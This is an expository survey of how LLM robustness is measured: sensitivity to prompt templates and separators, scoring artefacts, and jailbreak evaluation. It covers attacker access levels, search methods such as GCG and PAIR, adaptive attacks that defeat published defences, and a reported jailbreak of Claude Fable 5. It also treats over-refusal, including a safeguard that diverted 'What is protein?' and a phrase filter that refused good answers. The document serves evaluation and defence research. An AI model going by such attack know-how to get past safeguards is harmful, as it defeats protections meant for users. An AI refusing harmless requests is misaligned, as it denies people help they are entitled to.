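In both of those studies, the tester draws up the templates without regard to how the model responds. PromptRobust, from Zhu and colleagues, searches for the templates that do the most harm. Given an instruction P and a dataset of items x with correct answers y, the search looks for a change δ, within set limits, that maximises the total error

Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y),

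where f is the model and L measures how wrong its answer is. An attacker would set up the problem in the same way. Sclar and colleagues make the connection explicitly, noting that jailbreak research shares the technical problem of finding the lowest-performing prompt, though with a different aim. Here, the tasks are harmless ones such as judging whether a film review is positive.

Replacing words lowered performance more than introducing typos or adding irrelevant text. The average drop was 31% of the original level with one word-replacement method and 33% with another, although the summary of Zhu and colleagues' paper gives 39% for this kind of attack. Across all the attacks, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure probably understates the worst case, because attacking the model directly would have cost too much and Zhu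 and colleagues reused prompts found against ChatGPT. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average loss from about a third to about a fifth.

Some of the loss would have occurred without any attack. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type and attacked only the three that performed best. Prompts selected this way usually owe a little of their score to luck, so almost any rewording would tend to lower it. Replacing a word with a near-synonym can also change the instruction itself, though at least 85% of the people they asked found the altered prompts acceptable.

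In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which part of a prompt is the most fragile. They divided prompts into a role ("You are a sentiment classification agent"), a directive that states the task, additional information, a required output format and examples, then altered one part at a time. In their opening example, attacks that inserted stray symbols succeeded 30.1% of the time on the directive, compared with 7.3% on the role and 9.3% on the output format. Directives and additional information were also the more fragile parts in the wider experiments.

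It makes sense for a model to depend most on the sentence that tells it what to do. But Zheng and colleagues also deleted words and whole components, then kept only the 20% of altered prompts that a language model scored as most unusual compared with the original. Some of these prompts no longer specify the same task, so a wrong answer to them is weak evidence about robustness.

### A single separator

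Many benchmarks put a few worked examples before the question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between those examples, trying 30 options such as a new line, a comma and a hash sign. Depending on the separator, MMLU scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, enough for any of the three to be ranked first. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still varied by 16.1 points on MMLU, and on a test of common sense it varied more than the 8B version.

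GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. These figures imply that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The spread alone does not show that GPT-4o handled most separators tolerably and one very badly.

The effect also depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spread was 5.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.6 for the 70B version and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 10.5 for Gemma-2-9B, mostly because that model scored unusually well when the separator was a new line, which is what people would normally use.

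### A flaw in the models or in the scoring?

All of these results depend on a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The simplest programs look for an exact string at the start of the reply. If the correct answer is "B" and the model writes "I would choose B", the program marks it wrong. A template that elicits bare letters will then score higher than one that elicits sentences, even if the model chooses the same option each time.

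Another common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and takes the highest as its choice, ignoring its written reply. This rules out invalid answers, but the choice may differ from the answer the model would write.

Sclar and colleagues scored answers both by comparing probabilities and by exact matching. Most of their results, including the median spread of 7.5 points, come from comparing probabilities. With exact matching, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. In the Falcon models, accuracy under exact matching correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the share of replies that named any valid option. In the stereotype task, the scoring method changed which format was better. Removing the colons raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when they compared probabilities, but in their example for exact matching, the version with colons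 scored higher, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from how replies are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and scored the replies both by the usual rules and with a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer. When the judge replaced the usual rules, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates on ARC-Challenge fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. For the four open models, the average Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

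Two earlier models had the same problem, so the improvement is not due to newer models being better at handling varied prompts. Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 under the judge, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, which means the rules had been rejecting many correct answers.

When a judge scored the answers, Gemma-2-9B averaged 90% on ARC-Challenge and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 83%. In the separator study by Su and colleagues, they scored 70% and 48% with the best separator. A gap this wide suggests that the separator study's scoring missed many answers the models could have given, although the two studies also used different prompts, and Su and colleagues say that their procedure does not aim for the best scores.

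For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students, who did not know the purpose of the study, mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which the verdict, right or wrong, was the same for all twelve templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank correlation, usual rules | Rank correlation, model judge | Same human verdict under all 12 templates |
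|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 7 | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

On 73% of questions across all six benchmarks, changing the template never changed whether the answer was marked correct. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. On the other 27% of questions, and on nearly half of those in GPQA, changing the template changed the result at least once. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the models always chose the most probable next word.

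A question counts toward the 27% if even one of its twelve replies departs from the usual verdict. If each reply independently had a 2.6% chance of departing, about 73% of questions would still get the same verdict all twelve times. For GPQA, the corresponding chance is about 5%. GPQA is also hard enough that a small model must often guess, and a guess may well depend on whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers. The MATH templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording.

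Both sides can find support in the Gemma-2 results on ARC-Challenge. The model's accuracy varied by only half a point, but the verdict changed at least once on 14% of the sampled questions. Gains and losses largely cancelled out, as in Tran's tests of altered questions. The sensitivity on that benchmark was almost entirely an artefact of scoring for anyone measuring a model's average performance, but there is more reason for concern if someone wants the answer to a single question not to depend on how they ask it.

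The model rankings are also inconclusive. Among four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.8, so the average of 0.50 on GPQA means that the order often changed by more than that, even when a judge scored the answers. The correlation across all seven models was 0.90, but that group includes much stronger closed models, which easily keep their lead. Romanou and colleagues found that one perturbation reordered six open models in 63% of cases. This is evidence against the effect being purely an artefact, though their scoring also required an answer in a marked field.

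The size of the improvement probably depends on how well the rules could recognise correct answers in the forms the templates called for. Five of the twelve multiple-choice templates prescribe a phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will give a bare letter little probability as its first word, so comparing the probabilities of bare letters would be a poor guide to its choice. The format study by Sclar and colleagues included worked examples that showed where the answer should go, so its probability scores should suffer less from this problem, and some of its 7.5-point median may be real. On MATH, the rules accept equivalent expressions and did as well as the judge.

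A judge can also add variation to a model's scores. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across prompt templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

For some uses, it is right to score answers by a strict format rule. A program that reads a model's replies automatically may need exactly one letter, and a correct answer inside a sentence will break it. A wrongly formatted reply is then a failure to follow instructions, but it is no evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. If a benchmark counts format errors and wrong answers together in one accuracy score, readers cannot tell from the score which kind of failure occurred.

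Scores also vary with wording on open-ended tasks, where a model marks the answers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, made ten rewritten versions of each of 12,000 instructions, had Alibaba's Qwen-plus answer all 132,000 prompts, and had another model mark the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average marks had more stable marks, and the two measures shared about 70% of their variance. They call this a scaling law, but the ceiling of 100 would produce some of the relationship, since an instruction whose marks average 98 has little room to vary. Some of the rewrites add vague terms or unrelated historical trivia, so a lower mark may reflect a worse request. The study is therefore stronger evidence that unclear instructions lead to uneven answers than that models mishandle rewordings with the same meaning.

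### Proposed causes

Scoring cannot explain changes that human markers confirm, so the models themselves must respond to form to some extent. One possible explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Su and colleagues had a model look up a key in a list and return the value beside it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator between entries. Replacing a space with a new line raised the score for attention to the correct key by 25%. This suggests that a familiar separator helps the model identify where one entry ends and the next begins, but the experiment does not establish that the shift in attention caused the higher accuracy.

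Sclar and colleagues examined the list of numbers a model uses to represent the whole prompt just before it answers. A simple classifier given a compressed version of that list could tell which of ten formats the prompt had used, with at least 98% accuracy on every task they analysed. The model therefore still holds information about the format when it answers, although that information may not affect the answer.

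*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical account based on Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line.

1. A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. Let h₀ be the hidden state for one wording and h₁ the hidden state for another with the same meaning.
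2. From the hidden state, the model calculates the probability π of each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Take the token y that begins the correct answer, and compare log π(y) for the two wordings.
3. Let g be the gradient at h₀, which describes how fast log π(y) changes as each number in the hidden state changes. If the two hidden states are close together, the difference in log π(y) is approximately g · (h₁ − h₀).
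4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that product is at most ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states.

If this upper bound were close to zero, the model would have to give the correct token almost the same probability under both wordings. Liu and Chu measured the bound's two factors, the gradient and the distance, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the later ones, but the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound grew with it. They contrast this with an image classifier that pulls pictures of the same class together through much of the network. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart and so cannot guarantee to treat them equally.

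This upper bound allows for a large difference but does not prove that one occurs, as with Wang and colleagues' limit on the effect of altered questions. If the gradient had a length of 0.01 and the distance were 70, the bound would be 0.7, enough for the probability of the correct token to double. But if the hidden states differed in a direction that does not affect the output, the probability would not change. The straight-line approximation also holds only for small distances, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

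The distances for the language models and the image classifier are not on the same scale. For the images, every list of numbers was first rescaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that the language models' hidden states were not rescaled this way. Hidden states generally grow longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them could increase even if they pointed in increasingly similar directions.

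Better evidence comes from an experiment that forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer. This consistently reduced the observed sensitivity, which supports the idea that the distance between the states helps cause it, though making a model's internal states identical is almost certain to bring its outputs closer. Within each model family, models with a higher bound also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Typos moved the hidden state the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases.

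Liu and Chu also report that, in most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. Templates may not matter more than questions for accuracy, however, because a template that asks for a letter raises the scores of all the letters together, and the model may still choose the same one.

The thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* found that the combination of template and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variation in results on individual examples. A single template is rarely the best or the worst for every question. This fits the human-marked replies, where individual results changed often but the net change was small. It also limits what anyone can gain by searching for one ideal prompt.

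### Testing with many templates

The simplest remedy for evaluators is to test with more than one template. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats, particularly when comparing models. Mizrahi and colleagues propose three measures for different purposes, including the maximum and average scores over the templates. A developer who will build a product around one fixed instruction should look at the maximum, and confirm it on new items because a template can score highest by chance. A company that publishes a general-purpose model should report the average.

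The third measure, a combined score, is for applications whose users write their own instructions. It multiplies the maximum by 1 − (maximum − average), so a model scores lower the further its average falls below its maximum. On the rhyming task, Vicuna-13B reached 74% with its best template but averaged only 15%, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.59), or about 0.30. A model that scored 50% with every template would get 0.50 and rank above Vicuna-13B, despite its lower maximum.

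On most tasks, the top three models by average or by maximum were not the top three under the benchmark's own instruction. Checking the paraphrases by hand was largely unnecessary, since including the faulty ones left the rankings almost the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The method therefore needs little human labour, though every extra template adds another run through the benchmark. The scoring problem also remains, because an average over 200 templates is still too low if the scorer rejects correct answers for half of them.

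### Making models and prompts less sensitive

Some remedies change the prompt. Su and colleagues added a line naming the character that separated the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's average on the common-sense test rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. These figures are averages over separators, so they don't measure how much the spread narrowed.

Xie and colleagues built a program that rewrites vague requests using technical terms and explicit directions. For example, it changes "fix the code" into a request to debug the implementation according to syntax standards. In code generation, the rewriting reduced the variation in scores by 40.7% without lowering the average. The rewritten request is more specific than the original, so part of the gain comes from clarifying what the user wanted.

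Other methods correct the output. One gives the model a question with no content, such as "N/A", to find out which answers a template biases it towards, and then adjusts for that bias. Another words the question in several ways and combines the answers, which requires running the model several times. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* points out that these methods leave the model unchanged, so the sensitivity returns when the correction stops.

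Training on many phrasings of each instruction could make the model itself less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Fine-tuning on varied examples did not help in the separator study, but the data there contained no prompts with worked examples, so it did not train the relevant skill. Two other methods add a second training goal. PPCL penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between phrasings of the same example, and CoIN encourages it to represent equivalent instructions similarly.

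The thesis compared these approaches on four models, from two families and in two sizes, and found that different phrasings of the same examples can conflict during training. Each training step calculates adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. When the same examples came in several phrasings, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the adjustments, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

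Its remedy, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models. At each step, it discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction in which most phrasings move each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When training updated all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy.

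Training on more phrasings alone gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variance. PPCL and CoIN did not reliably reduce it either. PPCL made models more consistent on data like that used in training, but not on other tasks. CoIN was meant to draw together different wordings of one request, but it mostly drew together examples with the same correct label. A model can therefore improve at a task under every template and still change its answer to a particular question when the wording changes.

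## How resistance to jailbreak attacks is measured

A jailbreak test starts with requests that a model should refuse. The tester decides what the attacker may do, and a person or program then searches for inputs that get past the refusal. A judge scores the replies, and the tester reports the attack success rate, which is the share of requests on which the attack worked. Since there is no answer key, much of the work is deciding what counts as a success.

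Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), write the procedure in symbols. The attacker takes a request P that the model M would normally refuse and applies some transformation T to it. The model receives T(P) and replies with R = M(T(P)). The attack succeeds if the judge finds that R fulfils the original request P. If Sₖ is 1 when attempt k succeeds and 0 when it fails, the attack success rate over N attempts is

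α = (1/N) Σ Sₖ.

The definition puts no limit on T.

Researchers can calculate an attack's success rate per request or per try, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose an attack sends ten versions of each of 100 requests, and for 60 of the requests exactly one version works. Its success rate is 60% per request and 6% per try.

### Threat models and kinds of attacker

Xu and colleagues distinguish attackers mainly by their access. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the replies, as any customer can. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey with the same short title, adds a gray-box attacker, who sees some signals beyond the replies, such as the probabilities of possible next words.

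A threat model also sets out which attacks are excluded. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain the model or write the opening of its reply. Hong and colleagues test only single messages, which leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation. This omission is substantial because in Xu and colleagues' tests, a conversational attack succeeded on 53% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini, while the average over all thirteen attacks was 16.8%.

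There are three broad ways to search for a jailbreak. People can work by trial and error, drawing on what has worked before. A second language model can write candidate inputs and revise them after each reply. A numerical optimisation algorithm can calculate which changes to the input make a harmful reply more likely.

These searches differ greatly in how much computation they need. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, estimate that GCG, a well-known optimisation attack, runs the target model 256,000 times per request at its usual settings. PAIR, in which a second model writes the inputs, needs up to about 60,000 runs of the two models combined. Most papers report a single success rate, at whatever amount of computation gives the highest one. A fair comparison would hold either the amount of computation or the success rate constant across attacks.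 Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG gets much of its success in far fewer steps than researchers usually run.

The attacker's tools also affect the score. Hong and colleagues ran one attack against Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and changed only the assistant model that helped write the inputs. The success rate was 27% with one assistant and 61% with another. Two of the assistants sometimes refused to help, and these refusals counted as failed attacks, which made the target look safer.

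An attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tried, and a better attacker may succeed more often. Testers therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design against the particular defence under test. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

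### Low success rates and failed disguises

Hong and colleagues ran sixteen black-box attacks on eleven models, using the same 100 requests and the same judge throughout. The table shows eight of the models, all since superseded. Each figure is the percentage of requests that got a harmful reply.

| Model | No attack | Average of 16 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.8 |
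| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0 | 9.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 | 49.2 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 44.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 39.4 | 90.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2 | 24.8 | 71.0 |

GPT-5.2 resisted most of the attacks almost completely but resisted one poorly. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 55.2% of the requests when they were put plainly, but to only 24.8% on average when an attack disguised them. Many of the attacks encode or scramble the request, and a weak model often can't decipher it. On average, an attack turned 8.7% of Ministral's replies from safe to harmful and 38.9% from harmful to safe.

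The attack success rate is thus a net figure, like the drop in accuracy on altered questions, and a low rate can mean that the model didn't understand. Hong and colleagues ran five of the eleven models themselves and accessed the other six, the hosted models, only by sending requests. Attacks made 21.2% of replies newly harmful and 20.3% newly safe in the five models they ran themselves, compared with 20.4% and 4.2% in the hosted models. Attacks had a lower overall success rate on the hosted models (26.5% against 36.8%), but they produced new harm about equally often in both groups.

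### The choice of requests

Early studies often used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with repetitive wording. Some of its items concern drugs that are illegal only in certain countries, so a model can lose marks for an answer its developer allows. Three benchmarks from 2024 were designed to make testing more reliable. HarmBench covered 18 attacks and more than 30 models. JailbreakBench covered fewer attacks but also compared defences and judges. Both supplied standard versions of the attacks. StrongREJECT used requests written to break rules that several developers had in common.

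These sets are small, usually 100 to 500 requests according to Beyer and colleagues, and researchers often test only a part, sometimes as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two attacks tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Beyer and colleagues concede that a small set is enough when the effect is large. Showing that an attack raises the success rate from 5% to 90% doesn't take 1,000 requests. Most of the requests are also short, single messages in English, so the interval doesn't apply to long conversations or other languages.

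The choice of requests can determine the result. Hong and colleagues chose half of their 100 requests because models tended to answer them even without an attack, and the other half because models tended to refuse them. The first half leaves room to measure the effect of defences and the second half the effect of attacks, but a different mix would change the percentages in the table.

Published requests can also leak into training data, as benchmark questions do. A model trained on them looks safer because it may have learned to refuse those particular requests. Xu and colleagues ran two checks for this and concluded that exposure to HarmBench could not by itself explain why newer models did better on it.

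### Settings and the number of tries

Jailbreak success rates, like scores on ordinary benchmarks, can change with layout and other test settings that are unrelated to the strength of the attack or the model's refusal training. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured a success rate of 77% with the chat template that Meta recommends (the fixed layout that separates the user's words from the model's) and 85% with the one in a popular software library. Storing the model's parameters less precisely to save memory gave 71%, and leaving out the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) gave 47%. In a separate test on an older Llama model, mishandling one invisible space cut the rate by 28%.

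Most studies also have the model choose the most probable next word every time, so each input has only one reply. Commercial chatbots choose with some randomness. A model that refuses in the test may therefore sometimes comply in use, and an attacker can send the same input again.

Some attacks prepare one input and test it once, while others send many and stop at the first success. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should report results for the two kinds separately. More tries give an attack more chances to get a harmful reply, but also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 tries at a request will more often than not produce at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand.

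Even a strong attack can give inconsistent results. Xu and colleagues used each of thirteen attacks to generate ten inputs for each of twelve questions, and measured how much the outcomes varied. The attack with the highest average success rate across models, 66.6%, was also the most variable. On every question, some of its ten inputs worked and some failed, so a test with one input per question would give a different list of failures each time. The measure needs careful interpretation, because it counts an attack that fails all ten times as perfectly stable.

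### Judges

The crudest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check for a stock refusal phrase at the start of the reply. This method counts a rambling, useless answer as a successful attack and misses a harmful answer that opens with a disclaimer. Most studies now use a language model as the judge, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT each have their own.

Beyer and colleagues compared those two judges on more than five million replies. The attack success rates under the two judges differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models, even among models derived from the same original, Mistral 7B. Because the gap depends on the model and the attack, changing the judge can change the rankings. A defence can therefore seem to work because it changes the style of the replies in a way that one judge marks as safe.

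The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply, depending on how the request is described. The HarmBench judge receives a description of the harmful behaviour along with the reply. Hong and colleagues used it to judge saved replies from one attack twice, once with the original request as the description and once with the attacker's disguised version. The share of replies judged harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points across the four batches. In one batch of 100 replies, it was 10% with the original request and 94% with the disguised one. Their main judge, which saw only the reply, marked 44% of that batch as harmful. They had no human labels, so it is unclear which figure is closest to the truth.

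Xu and colleagues' survey has the same ambiguity. In defining a jailbreak, they give the judge the original request and explain why the disguised one is unsuitable, but their formula for the attack success rate uses the disguised one. This is probably a slip of notation. The formula, if applied as written to replies like those in Hong and colleagues' experiment, could count an attack that almost always failed as almost always successful.

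The choice of judge can determine whether a defence appears to help. One of the defences that Hong and colleagues tested, an optimised safety instruction, raised the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 points according to their main judge. The rate fell by 0.8 points according to the HarmBench judge, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and by 2.0 points according to a check for refusal phrases.

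A judge's verdicts have to be compared with human verdicts on each reply. A judge that counts ten failed attacks as successes and ten successful ones as failures gives the same overall success rate as a perfect judge. Xu and colleagues measure the difference in overall rates and also the agreement on individual replies, which would reveal such errors.

### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so jailbreak tests also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, a widely used set, contains questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Such questions are hard to write in large numbers. Beyer and colleagues criticise a larger set, OR-Bench, for including requests such as one for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt in order to learn the warning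 signs, which a developer may want the model to refuse.

Testing for over-refusal takes little compute, since each request needs only one reply and no search. But Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences report it thoroughly. Many instead report results on general ability tests, which rarely include requests that an overcautious model would refuse.

Hong and colleagues measured how nine defences affected performance on harmless tasks, using 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 open-ended requests. On the six hosted models, a filter that blocked replies containing listed phrases cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%. It also cut multiple-choice accuracy by 60.6 points, from 89.2%, mostly because it replaced good answers with refusals. A defence based on randomly altered copies of the prompt lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and the attack success rate by 3.8 points. The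 phrase filter is deliberately simple, so its results are weak evidence of how the trained classifiers that leading companies use would perform.

Counting refusals doesn't capture all the damage a defence can do to a model's performance. One defence reconstructs the user's prompt from the model's reply and answers the reconstruction. It lowered the hosted models' multiple-choice accuracy by 78.5 points but raised refusals by only 5.3 points, presumably because the reconstruction often failed to preserve the question.

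The best compromise in the study was PrimeGuard, which routes each request according to its apparent risk. On the five models that Hong and colleagues ran themselves, it cut the attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9% but also lowered accuracy by 4 points. Performance on the open-ended requests fell by 10 to 12 points.

### What a test of one model can establish

Pretraining, a model's initial training, starts from random parameters and is usually done once per model, so testers examine the result of a single run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model with the same weaknesses.

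One study used 25 data recipes, meaning collections of training text with particular filtering and mixing. For each recipe, the researchers took three models from separate pretraining runs and safety-trained two copies of each, with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They sent every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 replies to each prompt, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then correlated these per-prompt rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies.

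| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that almost always work on one model and also on the other | Leads of 10–20 points between two attack templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the change in a model's pattern of failures comes with a new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The prompts included 91 attack templates, each a fixed text wrapped around different harmful requests. The best template on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training changed, but in 27% when the pretraining run changed. A model could be matched to its sibling from the same run, out of 75 runs, 98% of the time from its failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts.

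The random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, was not the cause. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with the same seed on different hardware. Models from these repeats and the original correlated at only 0.844, close to the figure for different seeds. Tiny differences in how the chips do arithmetic are apparently enough to change the result of training.

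How often a model fails is a separate question from which prompts it fails on. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, with a wide uncertainty range (12% to 70%), and the pretraining run for about 32%. Still, when Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

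A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Two separately trained models share about two-thirds of the variation between prompts, because some attacks are strong and some requests are easy to refuse whatever the model. The 27% also partly reflects chance, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts and templates with similar results can easily swap ranks. That is presumably why even models from the same run disagreed on the best template a third of the time.

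The judge is a bigger weakness because it labelled refusals, and a reply that isn't a refusal need not be harmful. It also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which an audit corrected to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four of the models by hand and still found that models from the same run agreed more closely than models from different runs, so the main result doesn't depend on the judge alone. It is unknown whether the result holds for leading models, because the largest models in the study are tiny by current standards and repeated pretraining at full scale would be extremely expensive.

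Testing a single model is the right procedure for a company about to release it, because that is the model people will attack. Broader claims, such as that one training set produces safer models than another or that one attack is stronger than another, require tests on models from several pretraining runs. Jailbreaks that worked on an old model are also an incomplete test of a newly pretrained successor, even one made in the same way.

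### Leading models in 2026

Developers replace their leading models every few months, so published figures quickly go out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and reported on version 5.1 in September. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version's system card, or safety report, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on OpenAI's own test set and can't be compared with another developer's figure or with the table from Hong and colleagues. OpenAI also runs classifiers alongside the model to catch misuse, so a request that the model fails to refuse may still get no answer. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it retests against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.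 This catches old problems that return, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a new model may have different ones.

The result of a jailbreak test can depend on the safeguards around a model, as Anthropic's releases show. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has guardrails that restrict help with cybersecurity and biology, so a jailbreak test of Fable tests the model and its guardrails together. According to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, Anthropic said that it had hackers test Fable 5 extensively before release and that none got past the safeguards.

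Within weeks, someone found a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is for a known, fixed attack, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do against an attacker who had studied it.

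The same safeguards also caught harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system passed the question to a less capable model. The question soon got a normal answer.

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Unlike an attack success rate, this measure concerns only the worst jailbreak found, so there may have been any number of less severe ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. It handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt with safety instructions precedes every conversation.

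## What an average, a spread and a worst case each say

Tests in all three lines of work produce a grid with a row for each item and a column for each surface form. A cell holds 1 if the model behaved as intended and 0 if it didn't. The intended behavior is a correct answer in tests of altered questions and instruction wording, and a refusal in jailbreak tests. The three lines reduce this grid to a single number in different ways.

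The invented grid below has four items and four wordings. Wording 1 is the canonical prompt.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All items | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

Five measures follow from it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
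|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the canonical prompt | Share of 1s in the first column | 75% |
| Mean accuracy over surface forms | Share of 1s in the whole grid | 9/16 = 56% |
| Spread | Best column minus worst column | 25 points |
| Success under every form | Share of rows with no 0 | 25% |
| Failure under at least one form | Share of rows with any 0 | 75% |

An ordinary benchmark would report the model's 75% accuracy on the original wording. A study of altered questions would report the 56% average over all four wordings, or the drop from 75% on the original to an average of 50% on the other three. A study of instruction wording would report the spread of 25 points. A jailbreak study would treat the wordings as four tries at each request and report an attack success rate of 75%, which matches the benchmark's figure but counts items where at least one try made the model fail. Those items include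 D, which the model fails even without an attack, so rewording caused new failures only on B and C, half of the items.

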